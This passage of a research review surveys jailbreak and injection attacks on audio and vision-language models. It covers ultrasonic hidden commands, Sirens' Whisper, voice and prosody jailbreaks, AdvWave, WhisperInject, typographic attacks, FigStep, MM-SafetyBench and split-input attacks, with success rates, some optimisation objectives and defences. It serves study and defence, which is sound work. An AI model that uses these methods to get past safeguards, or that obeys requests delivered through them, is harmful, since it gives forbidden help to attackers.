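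NUIT is not strictly inaudible, because its frequencies, from 16 to 20 kHz, are within the normal range of human hearing, although most adults hear them poorly. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the band from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it.

### Sirens' Whisper and longer prompts

These attacks delivered short, familiar commands, which a recogniser can often make out even when the sound is distorted. A jailbreak prompt, meant to overcome a language model's refusals, is longer, and its exact wording matters more. In *Sirens' Whisper*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Ling, Hu and colleagues measured how common speakers and microphones distort near-ultrasound and corrected for the distortion in advance, which let them deliver whole jailbreak prompts.

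In the threat model, the attacker plays the signal through a consumer loudspeaker near the victim's device or hides it in a recording that the victim plays. The attack is black-box, so the attacker prepares the prompt on an open surrogate model. They have one attempt, which must last less than about a minute. In the standard test, a consumer loudspeaker played the signal and an iPhone 14 Pro recorded it from one metre away. The test used 50 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini gave the replies two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the model complied (the non-refusal score) and one for how specific and convincing the harmful content was.

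| Target model | What the model received | Non-refusal | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.925 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.740 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.813 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.503 |

For the first three models, the table gives the best result from prompts prepared on four open models. The scores for the last two come from prompts prepared on one open model.

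The highest score for a commercial model, 0.94, was for GLM-4-Air, which takes only text. The iPhone recorded the sound, a separate Alibaba service transcribed it, and the researchers gave the transcript to the model. The result therefore shows that a long prompt can pass through the air and the microphone with its wording largely intact, but not how a finished commercial assistant, with its own audio processing and safety filters, would respond. The results for GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo are better evidence about audio-language models, but there are only two and they differ widely. Ling and colleagues did not test any model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

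The sound delivers the prompt, but it is mainly the wording that overcomes the refusal. When the researchers removed the structured instructions from their prompts, the non-refusal score on Grok-4 fell from 0.78 to 0.18. They also played prompts from AutoDAN, an older text jailbreak method, through the same speaker. These scored up to 0.82 on both DeepSeek and Grok-4, slightly more than the researchers' own prompts. Jailbreaks that depend on strings of meaningless characters mostly failed, because speech software couldn't pronounce and transcribe them accurately.

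The delivery itself lost little effectiveness in harder conditions. On Grok-4, the score was 0.78 at one metre and 0.76 at four metres, a difference of one request in 50. It stayed between 0.72 and 0.78 when another speaker played office, restaurant, park or street noise. The score was 0.68 with a cheaper phone, the Redmi Note 12, and 0.70 with the speaker turned side-on to the microphone.

Ling and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the signal. In each trial, a listener heard one recording with the hidden signal and one without, then said which of the two a third recording matched. The 32 adults tested were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background sound, which is no better than guessing. However, the signal was between 17 and 22 kHz and the youngest listener was 21, so the study does not rule out that children or teenagers would notice it.

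A jailbreak is an odd goal for an attacker of this kind, since the harmful answer would go to the victim. An instruction to send a message or change a setting would be more useful to a third party. Ling and colleagues argue that the same channel could carry such instructions. This seems likely because the channel delivers speech accurately, but their experiments covered only jailbreaks. Attackers can also inject instructions without ultrasound. AudioHijack, for example, makes imperceptible changes to a recording within the audible range.

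### Interference below the range of hearing

Sounds below 20 Hz are also inaudible, and they can be recorded without the squared term. A device's ultrasound filter lets low frequencies through, and some phone microphones respond to them directly. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether such a sound could disrupt audio-language models. They did not try to deliver commands.

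They used an open Alibaba model to design one pattern of sound between 5 and 20 Hz, then added the same pattern to test recordings for six models. The largest effect was on StepAudio2 Mini, whose accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 75% to 8%. On general questions about speech, music and other sounds, the six models' accuracy fell by between 11 and 15 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, fell from 74% to 58%.

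Ordinary audible noise did about as much damage. Random noise of the same average strength reduced StepAudio2 Mini to 12% on the emotion test, and across the general questions the researchers found no statistically significant difference between their pattern and random noise. The new finding is therefore that inaudible interference can be this harmful.

It is uncertain whether this would happen in a real room, because the researchers added the sound to the recordings digitally and did not play it through the air. Ordinary laptop and phone speakers are poor at producing such low frequencies, so an attacker would need special equipment, and many devices weaken low frequencies as they record. In the listening test, 112 participants rated the noise in the altered recordings 1.33 on average, compared with 1.17 for the clean ones, on a scale where 7 means highly noticeable. But they listened through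 ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which may have played little of the added sound. A source strong enough to disrupt a device across a room might be noticeable in other ways, such as by making objects rattle.

### How far the experiments resemble real attacks

The evidence for all these attacks comes from researchers testing their own equipment, mostly indoors. It shows what is technically possible, but not how often anyone has used such an attack against a real victim.

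Some experiments show roughly how everyday conditions would affect an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues played background noise as loud as a café, an Apple Watch carried out an ultrasonic command to turn on airplane mode in 80% of trials. With noise as loud as a street, the rate fell to 30%. Their portable version, built from a phone, a small amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker, had a range of only 27 centimetres. Roy and colleagues' array had a much longer range, but its signal could not get through a closed window. Near-ultrasound from a video avoids both problems because the speaker is already in the room, but the attacker must get the victim to play the video while a suitable device is close by and nobody is watching its screen.

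Ling and colleagues reported their findings to the companies concerned before publication and withheld the code that generates the signal. They recorded their videos and measurements in controlled tests with consumer hardware. This is closer to everyday use than earlier work with laboratory signal generators, but the researchers still chose where to place the listeners and devices.

### Defences at the microphone

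The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Filtering later in the circuit does not work, because the squared term has already put a copy of the voice among the audible frequencies. The iPhone 6 Plus withstood NUIT and most of DolphinAttack. Xia and colleagues traced this to an amplifier with low gain, which keeps the squared term small. They advise against copying the design, because it also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. Roy and colleagues point out that a second microphone for ultrasound would easily reveal an attack, but a manufacturer can't add one to devices people already own.

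#### Traces of the squared term

Software can instead look for signs that a voice was sent as ultrasound. In the worked example, squaring left an unwanted 2 kHz tone beside the wanted one. With real speech, the unwanted part includes a faint rumble below 50 Hz that grows and fades with the voice. Natural speech has almost no energy at those frequencies, so Roy and colleagues first tried measuring the energy there, but fans, air conditioning and wind caused false alarms. Their final detector, LipRead, checks whether the rumble follows the rhythm of the speech and whether the sound wave is lopsided, since a squared signal is never negative.

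LipRead found 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Roy and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who knows how it works and adds noise to hide the rumble. The noise did not help much, because it was itself suspicious. The LipRead test was stronger than the one in the DolphinAttack study, where a classifier trained on ten recordings sorted all 14 test recordings correctly. But Roy and colleagues could not prove that LipRead would catch every attack. Xia and colleagues later reported that signals like NUIT's could evade the earlier software detectors.

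Xia and colleagues proposed a different check. If a device has picked up a command sent at near-ultrasonic frequencies, the recording should still contain the original signal at those frequencies, and software can compare it with the recovered voice. The check made no errors in simulation. Ling and colleagues then examined what three real devices record. The Redmi Note 12 kept the near-ultrasound, but the iPhone 14 Pro and a commercial Hikvision microphone have a filter that protects recording quality and removes the near-ultrasound before software can examine it, so the check cannot work on those two devices.

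#### Checking who is speaking

Some assistants are designed to respond only to their owner's voice. This gives limited protection because they typically check the voice only for the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri", and accept any voice for the command that follows. Xia and colleagues knew of no device that also checked the voice giving the command.

Attackers can also get past the voice check on the wake phrase. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could wake it. They also built a working "Hey Siri" by splicing together pieces of other words spoken in the owner's voice, including "he", "cake", "city" and "carry". Carlini and colleagues noted in 2016 that ten minutes of recordings were enough to imitate George W. Bush. They also warned that owners would switch the check off if it rejected them too often, and that it was poorly suited to shared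 household devices.

#### Lowering the quality or asking for confirmation

A simple filter made Carlini and colleagues' attack less effective. The recogniser could only just make out their distorted commands, so slightly degrading every recording reduced its accuracy more on those commands than on normal speech. When the filter removed a random 8% of each recording, correct transcriptions of the distorted commands fell from 42% to 27%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by about 1%. This approach is unlikely to work against ultrasound. Roy and colleagues found that software recognised words delivered by their array about as well as words spoken by people, so a filter would reduce accuracy equally on both.

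The same team trained a classifier that caught 99.8% of distorted commands like those in its training data, but only 69% of those made with the white-box method, which were not in that data. They also considered having the device beep after each command, which is easy to add but also easy to ignore, or making the user answer a spoken puzzle before any risky action. Google's speech recogniser solved more than two-thirds of one popular set of these puzzles, so an attacker's software could probably have answered them too.

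Transcript filters still work against the ultrasonic attacks because the speech recognition software transcribes the hidden command as ordinary words, but the transcript of "open the door" is the same whether the command came from the owner or an attacker.

#### Asking for a second recording

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed a defence against their own low-frequency attack. A detector compares how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies with examples of clean and disrupted recordings. The system asks the user to repeat the request only if the first recording looks suspicious. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to rely on what is consistent between them.

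When the second recording was clean, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.5% to 46.1% across the six models. This was better than suppressing the low frequencies. The gain was smaller when the interference continued during the second recording, which an attacker could easily arrange by leaving the sound on.

False alarms are the main drawback. A detector trained on a mixture of recordings did well on most tests, but on emotional speech about one alarm in five was false. When the researchers trained it only on people reading aloud, the share rose to two in five. Each false alarm makes the user repeat a request, and the extra recording can make the answer worse. In a test where every clean request triggered a repeat, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni on general audio questions fell from 75% to 62%, although most other results changed little.

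## Altered and performed speech, from 2018

A user who wants a forbidden answer from their own assistant can use audible sound instead of ultrasound. Researchers have adapted two older kinds of attack for this purpose. The first is computed changes to audio, which they originally used to make speech recognisers transcribe the wrong words. The second is text jailbreaks, which anyone can read aloud.

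### Making a recogniser write a chosen sentence

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied the method behind adversarial images to speech. Researchers had built earlier hidden commands from scratch, but Carlini and Wagner slightly changed an existing recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed a sentence they chose. This was a white-box attack on Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser.

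A sentence is a harder target than a label. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 slices a second and gives each slice a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. Software then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so "a a b _ _ b" becomes "abb". Many other sequences also reduce to "abb", and the probability of "abb" is the sum over all of them. Developers already used this sum to train recognisers and had an efficient way to compute it. An attacker can therefore work backwards from a sentence to the individual values in the recording, by solving

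minimise |*δ*|² + *c* × *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*, *t*), subject to dB(*δ*) − dB(*x*) ≤ *τ*.

Here *x* is the recording, *δ* is the change, *t* is the sentence the attacker wants, and *ℓ* is a number that falls as *t* becomes more probable. The weight *c* sets how much producing the sentence counts relative to keeping the change small. The last part limits the loudest point of the change, measured in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording, to at most *τ*. Each time the search succeeded, Carlini and Wagner lowered *τ* and searched again, until they found no quieter solution.

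Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong sentences for each at random, and got an exact transcription of the wrong sentence every time. The change they made to a recording was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording itself, so its largest value was about 3% of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The change was usually between 15 and 45 decibels quieter, or between about 18% and 0.6% of the recording's largest value, and a listener would be much more likely to hear the louder changes.

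The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences, although this took a louder change, on average 20 decibels below the music. Carlini and Wagner could also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence, which would hide the speech from any software that searches transcripts. They gave the altered files directly to the recogniser and did not test whether the attack would still work if the audio were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

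*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) showed in the same month that an attacker could manage a simpler task without access to the model's parameters. The researchers added faint noise to recordings and made a speech classifier give the label they chose 87% of the time.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues wrote that people could easily identify the changes in earlier attacks on speech recognisers. They hid their own changes with auditory masking, in which a loud sound stops people from hearing a quieter one close to it in pitch and time, so an attacker can change the recording more where it is loud. The altered recordings still produced the chosen sentence every time, and a listening study confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Qin and colleagues also made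 changes that survived simulated room distortions.

### From transcripts to answers

All these attacks changed a speech recogniser's transcript. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, processes audio directly, so an attacker can target the model's answer without changing the words. The way someone speaks, or the background noise, may be enough to affect whether the model refuses.

Since then, researchers have tested text jailbreaks read aloud or acted out, recordings with ordinary edits such as changed speed or added noise, and computed perturbations like those used against DeepSpeech. Anyone can perform a jailbreak, but computing a perturbation usually requires the model's parameters and hardware to run the model.

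### Jailbreaks read aloud or acted out

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, first tested five text jailbreaks that had worked well on earlier OpenAI models. They converted the jailbreaks and 30 forbidden questions in six categories to synthetic speech, then played the audio from a laptop about 10 centimetres from a phone running the ChatGPT app. GPT-4o answered 23% of the questions when they were played alone, but only 3% when a jailbreak came first.

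Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons why known jailbreaks worked poorly when spoken to GPT-4o. OpenAI may have had a safeguard that recognised them, since most drew a short refusal even when the question that followed was "What is one plus one?" The prompts were also too long for conversation, taking 171 seconds to speak on average, and GPT-4o sometimes began replying during a pause, before it had received the question.

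The researchers then wrote three short prompts that presented the request as part of a fictional story and delivered each in two steps. The success rate rose to an average of 78%, ranging from 47% for pornography to 93% for fraud.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o received the audio itself in this experiment. ChatGPT's older voice mode transcribed speech before passing it to the language model, and the new mode was still in a limited trial when OpenAI published its system card in August 2024. If the app was still transcribing speech in May, when the study took place, Shen and colleagues tested a text jailbreak transcribed from speech.

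*Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports a 98% success rate for attacks using spoken stories on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that takes audio and was old by then. Changing the style of delivery also made two existing attacks more successful, but the researchers kept the highest-scoring style in each round, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

#### The same words in a different voice

A story changes the wording as well as the delivery. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) kept the wording fixed to measure the effect of delivery alone. They used text-to-speech software to speak 100 harmful requests in six ways: neutral, panicked, angry, commanding, fast and whispered. They removed five requests, mostly because the software had not spoken the words accurately, leaving 95. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three automatic judges found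 the reply harmful and the reply contained more than a few words of harmful content.

Qwen2-Audio, an open Alibaba model, gave a harmful answer to 4 of the 95 requests in the neutral voice, 32 when the speech was fast, 35 when it was angry and 38 when it was panicked. At least one of the six deliveries drew a harmful answer for 44 requests. The commanding version used a different speaker, but the total was still 40 without it, so the change of speaker explains little of the effect. GPT-4o was more resistant. At least one delivery worked for 15 requests (16%), compared with about 2% for a single attempt in the neutral voice.

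Qian and Li also compared emotional delivery with emotional wording. On Qwen2-Audio, emotional wording in a flat voice worked for 11 requests and neutral wording in an emotional voice worked for 44, so they concluded that the voice matters more. But the 44 is the total for the whole set of deliveries, which gave the voice several chances at each request. The panicked voice alone is a fairer comparison. It worked for 38 requests, which still supports the conclusion, at least for this model. Neither model was current in 2026, and the difference between them suggests that the effect on newer assistants could be much smaller or larger.

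### Speed, noise, echo and other ordinary edits

The GPT-4o system card reports "anecdotal evidence" from OpenAI's own testing that the model's safety became less robust when the input audio was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes. OpenAI saw similar decreases in robustness when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking, intentionally or not. It gave no rates and listed the problem among those for which safeguards were at an early stage.

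OpenAI had better evidence about accents. It tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in safety behaviour between voices. But it generated the test speech with software, and acknowledged that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Its testers had seen problems in similar conditions.

Qian and Li found that Qwen2-Audio gave eight times as many harmful answers to fast speech as to neutral speech. Speed may not account for the whole increase, because other properties of the sound may have changed with it and the model may have misheard some words.

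An attacker can also try many random changes to features such as speed, pitch and background noise, and keep a version that works. This is called Best-of-N jailbreaking. When Qian and Li ran it with about 7,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 41% of requests to Qwen2-Audio and 13% of those to GPT-4o. Because each request was tried so many times, these success rates are weak evidence of how dangerous any particular noise or echo is. A company could stop most such attacks if it noticed thousands of near-identical forbidden requests from one account, but nobody can monitor or limit requests to a model the attacker has downloaded.

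*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) provides a toolbox for editing recordings and a set of spoken requests in original and edited forms. Some requests are openly harmful, and others only imply the harm. Testers can run the same edits on several models, which OpenAI's anecdotal observations did not allow.

### Computed sounds

#### AdvWave

In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) computed jailbreaks for three open audio-language models. Where a model converts sound into discrete tokens, which interrupts the gradient, they first searched for a sequence of sound tokens that made a harmful reply likely, then computed a sound that the encoder would convert into those tokens.

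They also tailored the target reply to each model by asking it a harmless version of the request, such as how to make a cake instead of a bomb, and copying the form of its answer. In tests on all three models, this worked better than always aiming for a reply that began with "Sure!"

The computed sound comes after the spoken request and resembles a city noise, such as a car horn, a barking dog or an air conditioner. The request stays audible, so a listener or a transcript filter could still recognise it as harmful. The table shows the percentage of 520 requests for which a language model judged the reply harmful and relevant. For the AutoDAN column, software read that method's text prompts aloud.

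| Model | Request alone | AutoDAN read aloud | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3 | 0.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| Llama-Omni | 52.3 | 24.2 | 75.1 |

AdvWave's result on Llama-Omni is less impressive than the other two because the model was poorly protected to begin with. Unaltered requests succeeded 52% of the time, or 93% when the researchers counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

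Kang and colleagues describe the altered audio as indistinguishable from natural sounds, but their own stealth score, which combines two measurements of the signal with people's judgements, doesn't fully support this. Unaltered recordings scored 1. AdvWave's scored about 0.71, well above the text jailbreaks read aloud, which averaged between 0.27 and 0.47.

Sounds computed on SpeechGPT performed poorly against GPT-4o, much as computed images usually fail on models other than those used to make them. For closed models, Kang and colleagues therefore used a different method under the same name. In each of up to 30 attempts, a language model rewrites the request, software reads it aloud, and a judge scores the answer to guide the next attempt. This raised the average success rate on GPT-4o from 8% for plain spoken requests to 99%. The method uses no computed noise, so the result belongs with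 the spoken jailbreaks and measures GPT-4o's resistance to repeated persuasion.

#### WhisperInject

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) presents WhisperInject, a white-box method that, unlike AdvWave, needs no harmful request in the recording. It makes a model give a harmful answer to a recording in which a person hears only a harmless phrase, such as "How's the weather today?"

In the first stage, the researchers alter a spoken version of the harmful request and sample the model's answers. GPT-4o-mini scores how harmful each answer is, and the search moves towards changes that produce higher scores. In the second stage, they discard the request and alter the harmless phrase until the model is likely to produce the highest-scoring answer from the first stage.

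On Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, the attack succeeded on 70% of requests when it used the model's own answer as the target, compared with 17% when it used an answer written by another model. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that the target should match the way a model normally replies.

The researchers tested five small open models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. On 100 requests from the JailbreakBench test set, the average success rate was 46%, 59% or 75%, depending on which of three automatic evaluators scored the replies. On 23 requests from AdvBench, it was between 71% and 81%. People who read replies from three of the models judged 78% of those replies harmful.

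In a listening test, five people identified the spoken phrase correctly in all 66 clips. They heard only two phrases, so repetition may have helped them, and their correct answers don't show that the distortion went unnoticed. The researchers say it may be noticeable. Each value in the recording could change by up to 20% of the maximum. This limit is about seven times the average peak change in Carlini and Wagner's attack, when that change is measured against a recording that uses the full range.

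Common processing often weakened the attack. The table shows the percentage of the 23 AdvBench requests that still succeeded after processing, according to the strictest of the three evaluators. Each request accounts for about 4 percentage points.

| Processing | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 87.0 | 78.3 |
| High-quality MP3 (128 kbps) | 69.6 | 26.1 | 34.8 |
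| High-quality AAC (128 kbps) | 56.5 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| Moderate added noise | 73.9 | 30.4 | 52.2 |
| Reduced to telephone-like quality | 43.5 | 13.0 | 17.4 |

MP3 compression stopped most of the attacks on the Qwen models but did not reduce their net success on Phi-4. A company could not rely on compression alone, especially because the researchers did not create new attacks designed to survive it. They also did not test whether the attacks worked when played through the air or transferred to other models.

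WhisperInject has limited use as an ordinary jailbreak, because an attacker who completes the first stage already has the harmful answer. It is more important as evidence that filters on the input could miss an attack. A person checking the recording would find nothing wrong with the words, and a transcript might look equally innocent, although the researchers did not test this with a speech recogniser. A filter that reads the model's answers could still catch the harmful text.

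### Comparing attacks and defences in JALMBench

These studies used different models, requests, numbers of attempts and judges, so their success rates cannot show which approach works best. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test of 12 models, eight attacks and five defences.

AdvWave had the highest success rate, averaging 96.2%. Peng and colleagues obtained this figure with the version for closed models, which rewords spoken requests and uses no computed sound. The version with computed sound reached 81.2% on three open models. Because the two versions were tested on different models, the 15-point gap is only a rough guide. Still, an attacker who can reword a request repeatedly seems to gain little from computing a sound.

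The five defences were less successful. According to *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, JALMBench showed that defences taken from other kinds of multimodal model gave limited protection. Peng and colleagues also measured how much each defence reduced the model's usefulness, because a system that refused every request would stop all jailbreaks but be useless. Models can refuse too much even without an added defence. In OpenAI's spoken tests, GPT-4o avoided needless refusals only 82% of the time.

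*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares defences on ten open models and counts both added delay and refusals of harmless requests as drawbacks. Delay matters more in speech than in text. GPT-4o responds to audio in 320 milliseconds on average, so a filter that took half a second before each reply would more than double the pause in a conversation.

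## Requests written into pictures or split across inputs, from 2021

Computed attacks on pictures and sound usually require access to a model's parameters, but anyone with a pen and paper can mislead some image models. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. When they put wrong labels on everyday objects, CLIP often identified the object as whatever the label named. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows the best-known example, an apple that CLIP identified as an iPod because of a handwritten note.

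Goh and colleagues linked this to individual units in the network, called neurons, that respond to the same idea in several forms. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". A written word can therefore produce much the same signal inside CLIP as the thing it names. If the word's signal is stronger than the signal from the object in the picture, CLIP gives the wrong label. The researchers called this a typographic attack.

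To measure the effect, the researchers overlaid words on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP label 95% of the photographs as waste containers. "Shark" produced the label "great white shark" for 62%, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" for 36%. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so a word chosen at random would probably do worse. CLIP also had to choose one label from a fixed list, which had no labels for an object with a word written across it.

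The Decoder reported that OpenAI considered the weakness a peculiarity of CLIP. Other developers then built CLIP's encoder into vision-language models such as LLaVA and deliberately trained them to read text in pictures.

### Writing a refused request in a picture

A model that reads text in pictures can help with menus, forms and screenshots, but it also lets users send the same words either typed or in a picture. Words in a picture reach the language model as image vectors instead of tokens, so a model that learned to refuse mainly from typed examples may not refuse the same request in a picture.

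This kind of jailbreak is black-box and needs almost no computing power.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a simple method. Software rewords a forbidden question as text for the model to complete and turns that text into a picture. The user then sends the picture with a typed instruction, harmless by itself, to complete the text.

The researchers tested FigStep on 500 requests across ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. They tried each request five times on six open models. People judged all the replies, and a request counted as a success if any of its five replies gave the forbidden help. The average success rate was 45% for typed questions and 82.5% for FigStep.

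That average combines very different results from individual models. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8% to 87%, but it started low because it handled typed questions badly when there was no picture, often replying that the image did not contain the answer, rather than because it was cautious. One version of MiniGPT-4 already answered 83% of the typed questions, so FigStep could add little.

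FigStep's effect was clearest on a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 Chat, a language model with thorough safety training. On seven topics, including crime, hate speech and malware, the model gave forbidden help in response to 5% of typed questions and 77% of FigStep requests. On the other three topics, which concern expert advice, it answered 67% of questions even when they were typed.

Gong and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using 50 of the requests. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

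| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| FigStep's picture alone | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| The question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep in full | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Moving a question into a picture did little by itself to help the attack, and on LLaVA it removed the risk altogether. The attack also needed wording that drew the model into completing a task. But when the researchers typed exactly the same words instead of putting some of them in a picture, the success rate was 32 percentage points lower on LLaVA and 60 points lower on MiniGPT-4.

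#### MM-SafetyBench

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, built a larger test around a similar idea. They took 1,680 questions in 13 categories and picked out the key phrase in each, such as the name of a weapon. They then made three pictures for every question: a computer-generated photograph of the subject, the key phrase in writing, and the two together. In the typed question, they replaced the key phrase with a reference to the picture. They tested 12 models on the resulting 5,040 pairs of text and picture.

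The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for the smaller of two versions of LLaVA-1.5. It separates the five categories that cover political topics and professional advice, where the model answered most questions anyway.

| What the model received | Eight categories, such as crime and hate speech | Five on politics and professional advice | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question only | 11 | 88 | 41.0 |
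| Generated photograph | 16 | 92 | 45.4 |
| Written key phrase | 55 | 98 | 71.5 |
| Photograph and written phrase | 56 | 99 | 72.1 |

The written phrase accounts for nearly all of the effect. Adding the photograph raised the overall rate by 0.6 points, and by 0.8 points on the larger version of LLaVA. In the eight categories where the model normally resisted, the written phrase made it about five times as likely to comply. The average increase across all 13 categories is smaller because the rate in the other five had little room to rise.

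Liu and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is safe. Some models misread the picture or described it instead of answering. IDEFICS, for example, avoided harmful answers largely by writing about something irrelevant.

A typed reminder to refuse harmful questions reduced the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 77% to 16% in a smaller version of the test, but it helped other models less. Gong and colleagues tried a similar reminder against FigStep, and the success rate on the larger LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 92%. It is unclear why the results differ so much, because the two studies used different attacks and reminders, but a developer could not rely on a reminder alone.

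#### Results on newer models

All these models are now old, but Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated both attacks on newer ones in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*. They used 350 of Gong and colleagues' requests, leaving out the topics on expert advice, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

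| Model | Typed request | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 33.4 | 83.1 | 42.0 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 16.0 | 31.7 | 3.7 |
| VLGuard | 30.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6 | 20.0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

On GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, both attacks succeeded less often than typing the request. FigStep still worked slightly better than typing on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its advantage was larger on two of the open models. The original versions of these attacks are therefore mostly a problem for models with weak safety training. More elaborate attacks in the same study succeeded much more often, so these results don't show that GPT-5 is safe with pictures.

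### Splitting a request into harmless parts

FigStep puts the whole forbidden request in one picture, where a person or a filter can read it. An attacker can also split the request into parts that each look harmless, so the forbidden meaning appears only when the model combines them.

Suppose a museum tells its visitor assistant not to reveal where it stores a certain painting. A user types "Which room is this kept in?" and attaches a postcard of the painting. The question and the postcard amount to a request for the secret only when combined. The museum can't block either one alone, because visitors ask the same question about hundreds of objects on display and send the postcard to learn about the artist.

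Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, used a split of this kind and also hid the picture's subject. The typed part is a vague instruction about "this", and the picture supplies the forbidden subject. To hide the subject, the attacker starts with an ordinary picture and changes its pixels until the encoder produces almost the same vectors as it would for a picture of the subject. In symbols, the attacker looks for a picture *x* that will

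minimise |*E*(*x*) − *E*(*t*)|,

where *t* is the picture of the forbidden subject and *E*(*x*) and *E*(*t*) are the encoder's outputs. A person sees a harmless image. The language model sees only the encoder's output, so it receives nearly the same information as if the user had sent *t*.

The attacker needs the parameters of the encoder but not the language model. This is a much weaker requirement than in the attacks by Carlini et al. and Qi et al., because many developers use a public encoder such as CLIP without changing it. The attack is also reusable because the picture does not depend on the typed instruction, so ten pictures and ten instructions can be combined into 100 different requests.

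Shayegani and colleagues sent 6,400 queries on eight forbidden topics to two open models. They compared four targets for the encoder's output: a picture of the subject, a picture of its written name, a picture containing both, and CLIP's vector for the typed name. The three picture targets worked considerably better than the typed name. CLIP is trained to place matching pictures and text close together, but their vectors are evidently not interchangeable once they reach the language model.

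Gong and colleagues later measured how hiding the subject affects the attack's success rate. They used 150 requests that MiniGPT-4 had refused when typed. A readable picture of a harmful word succeeded on 25% of them, and the hidden version on 27%. FigStep, which puts a whole instruction in the picture, fell only from 69% to 66% when they hid its text in the same way, but it then also required access to the encoder.

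Attackers can also split the text across pictures. Gong and colleagues cut the key words into fragments and put them in three pictures, so that no single picture contained a readable harmful phrase. This raised the success rate from 34% to 70% against GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, and from 48% to 62% against GPT-4o. In 2024, *Decompose, Recompose, and Conquer* added both a version in which colours stand for parts of the message and a test set for attacks that use several pictures.

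### Gaps in training and separate checks

Researchers have proposed two causes for these failures. One is that developers mainly used typed examples to teach models to refuse, so the refusals do not carry over to pictures. The other is that the model or the filters around it check each input separately, without assessing what the inputs mean together.

These explanations predict different results. If the training is the cause, a complete request in a single picture should work, and safety training with pictures should stop this from working. If separate checks are the cause, a model that refuses the complete request as text or as a picture should still answer when the user splits it into harmless parts.

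FigStep is good evidence of a gap in training. Its picture contains the whole request, so even a check of the picture alone could have caught it, but the picture worked much better than typing the same words. The researchers also ran the open models themselves, without a company's filters, so the failure must lie in the models.

Gong and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models by comparing the vectors for harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups of vectors were clearly separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when the questions were in pictures. In CogVLM, they overlapped in both cases. The comparison relied on plots that compress the vectors to two dimensions, and a pattern in the vectors need not control what the model does. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) summarises several studies in which models represented a request as harmful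 but did not act on it.

There is more direct evidence that refusals depend on the formats covered in safety training. VLGuard, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received extra safety training with pictures, complied with 30% of typed requests but only 8% of FigStep requests, the reverse of the usual pattern.

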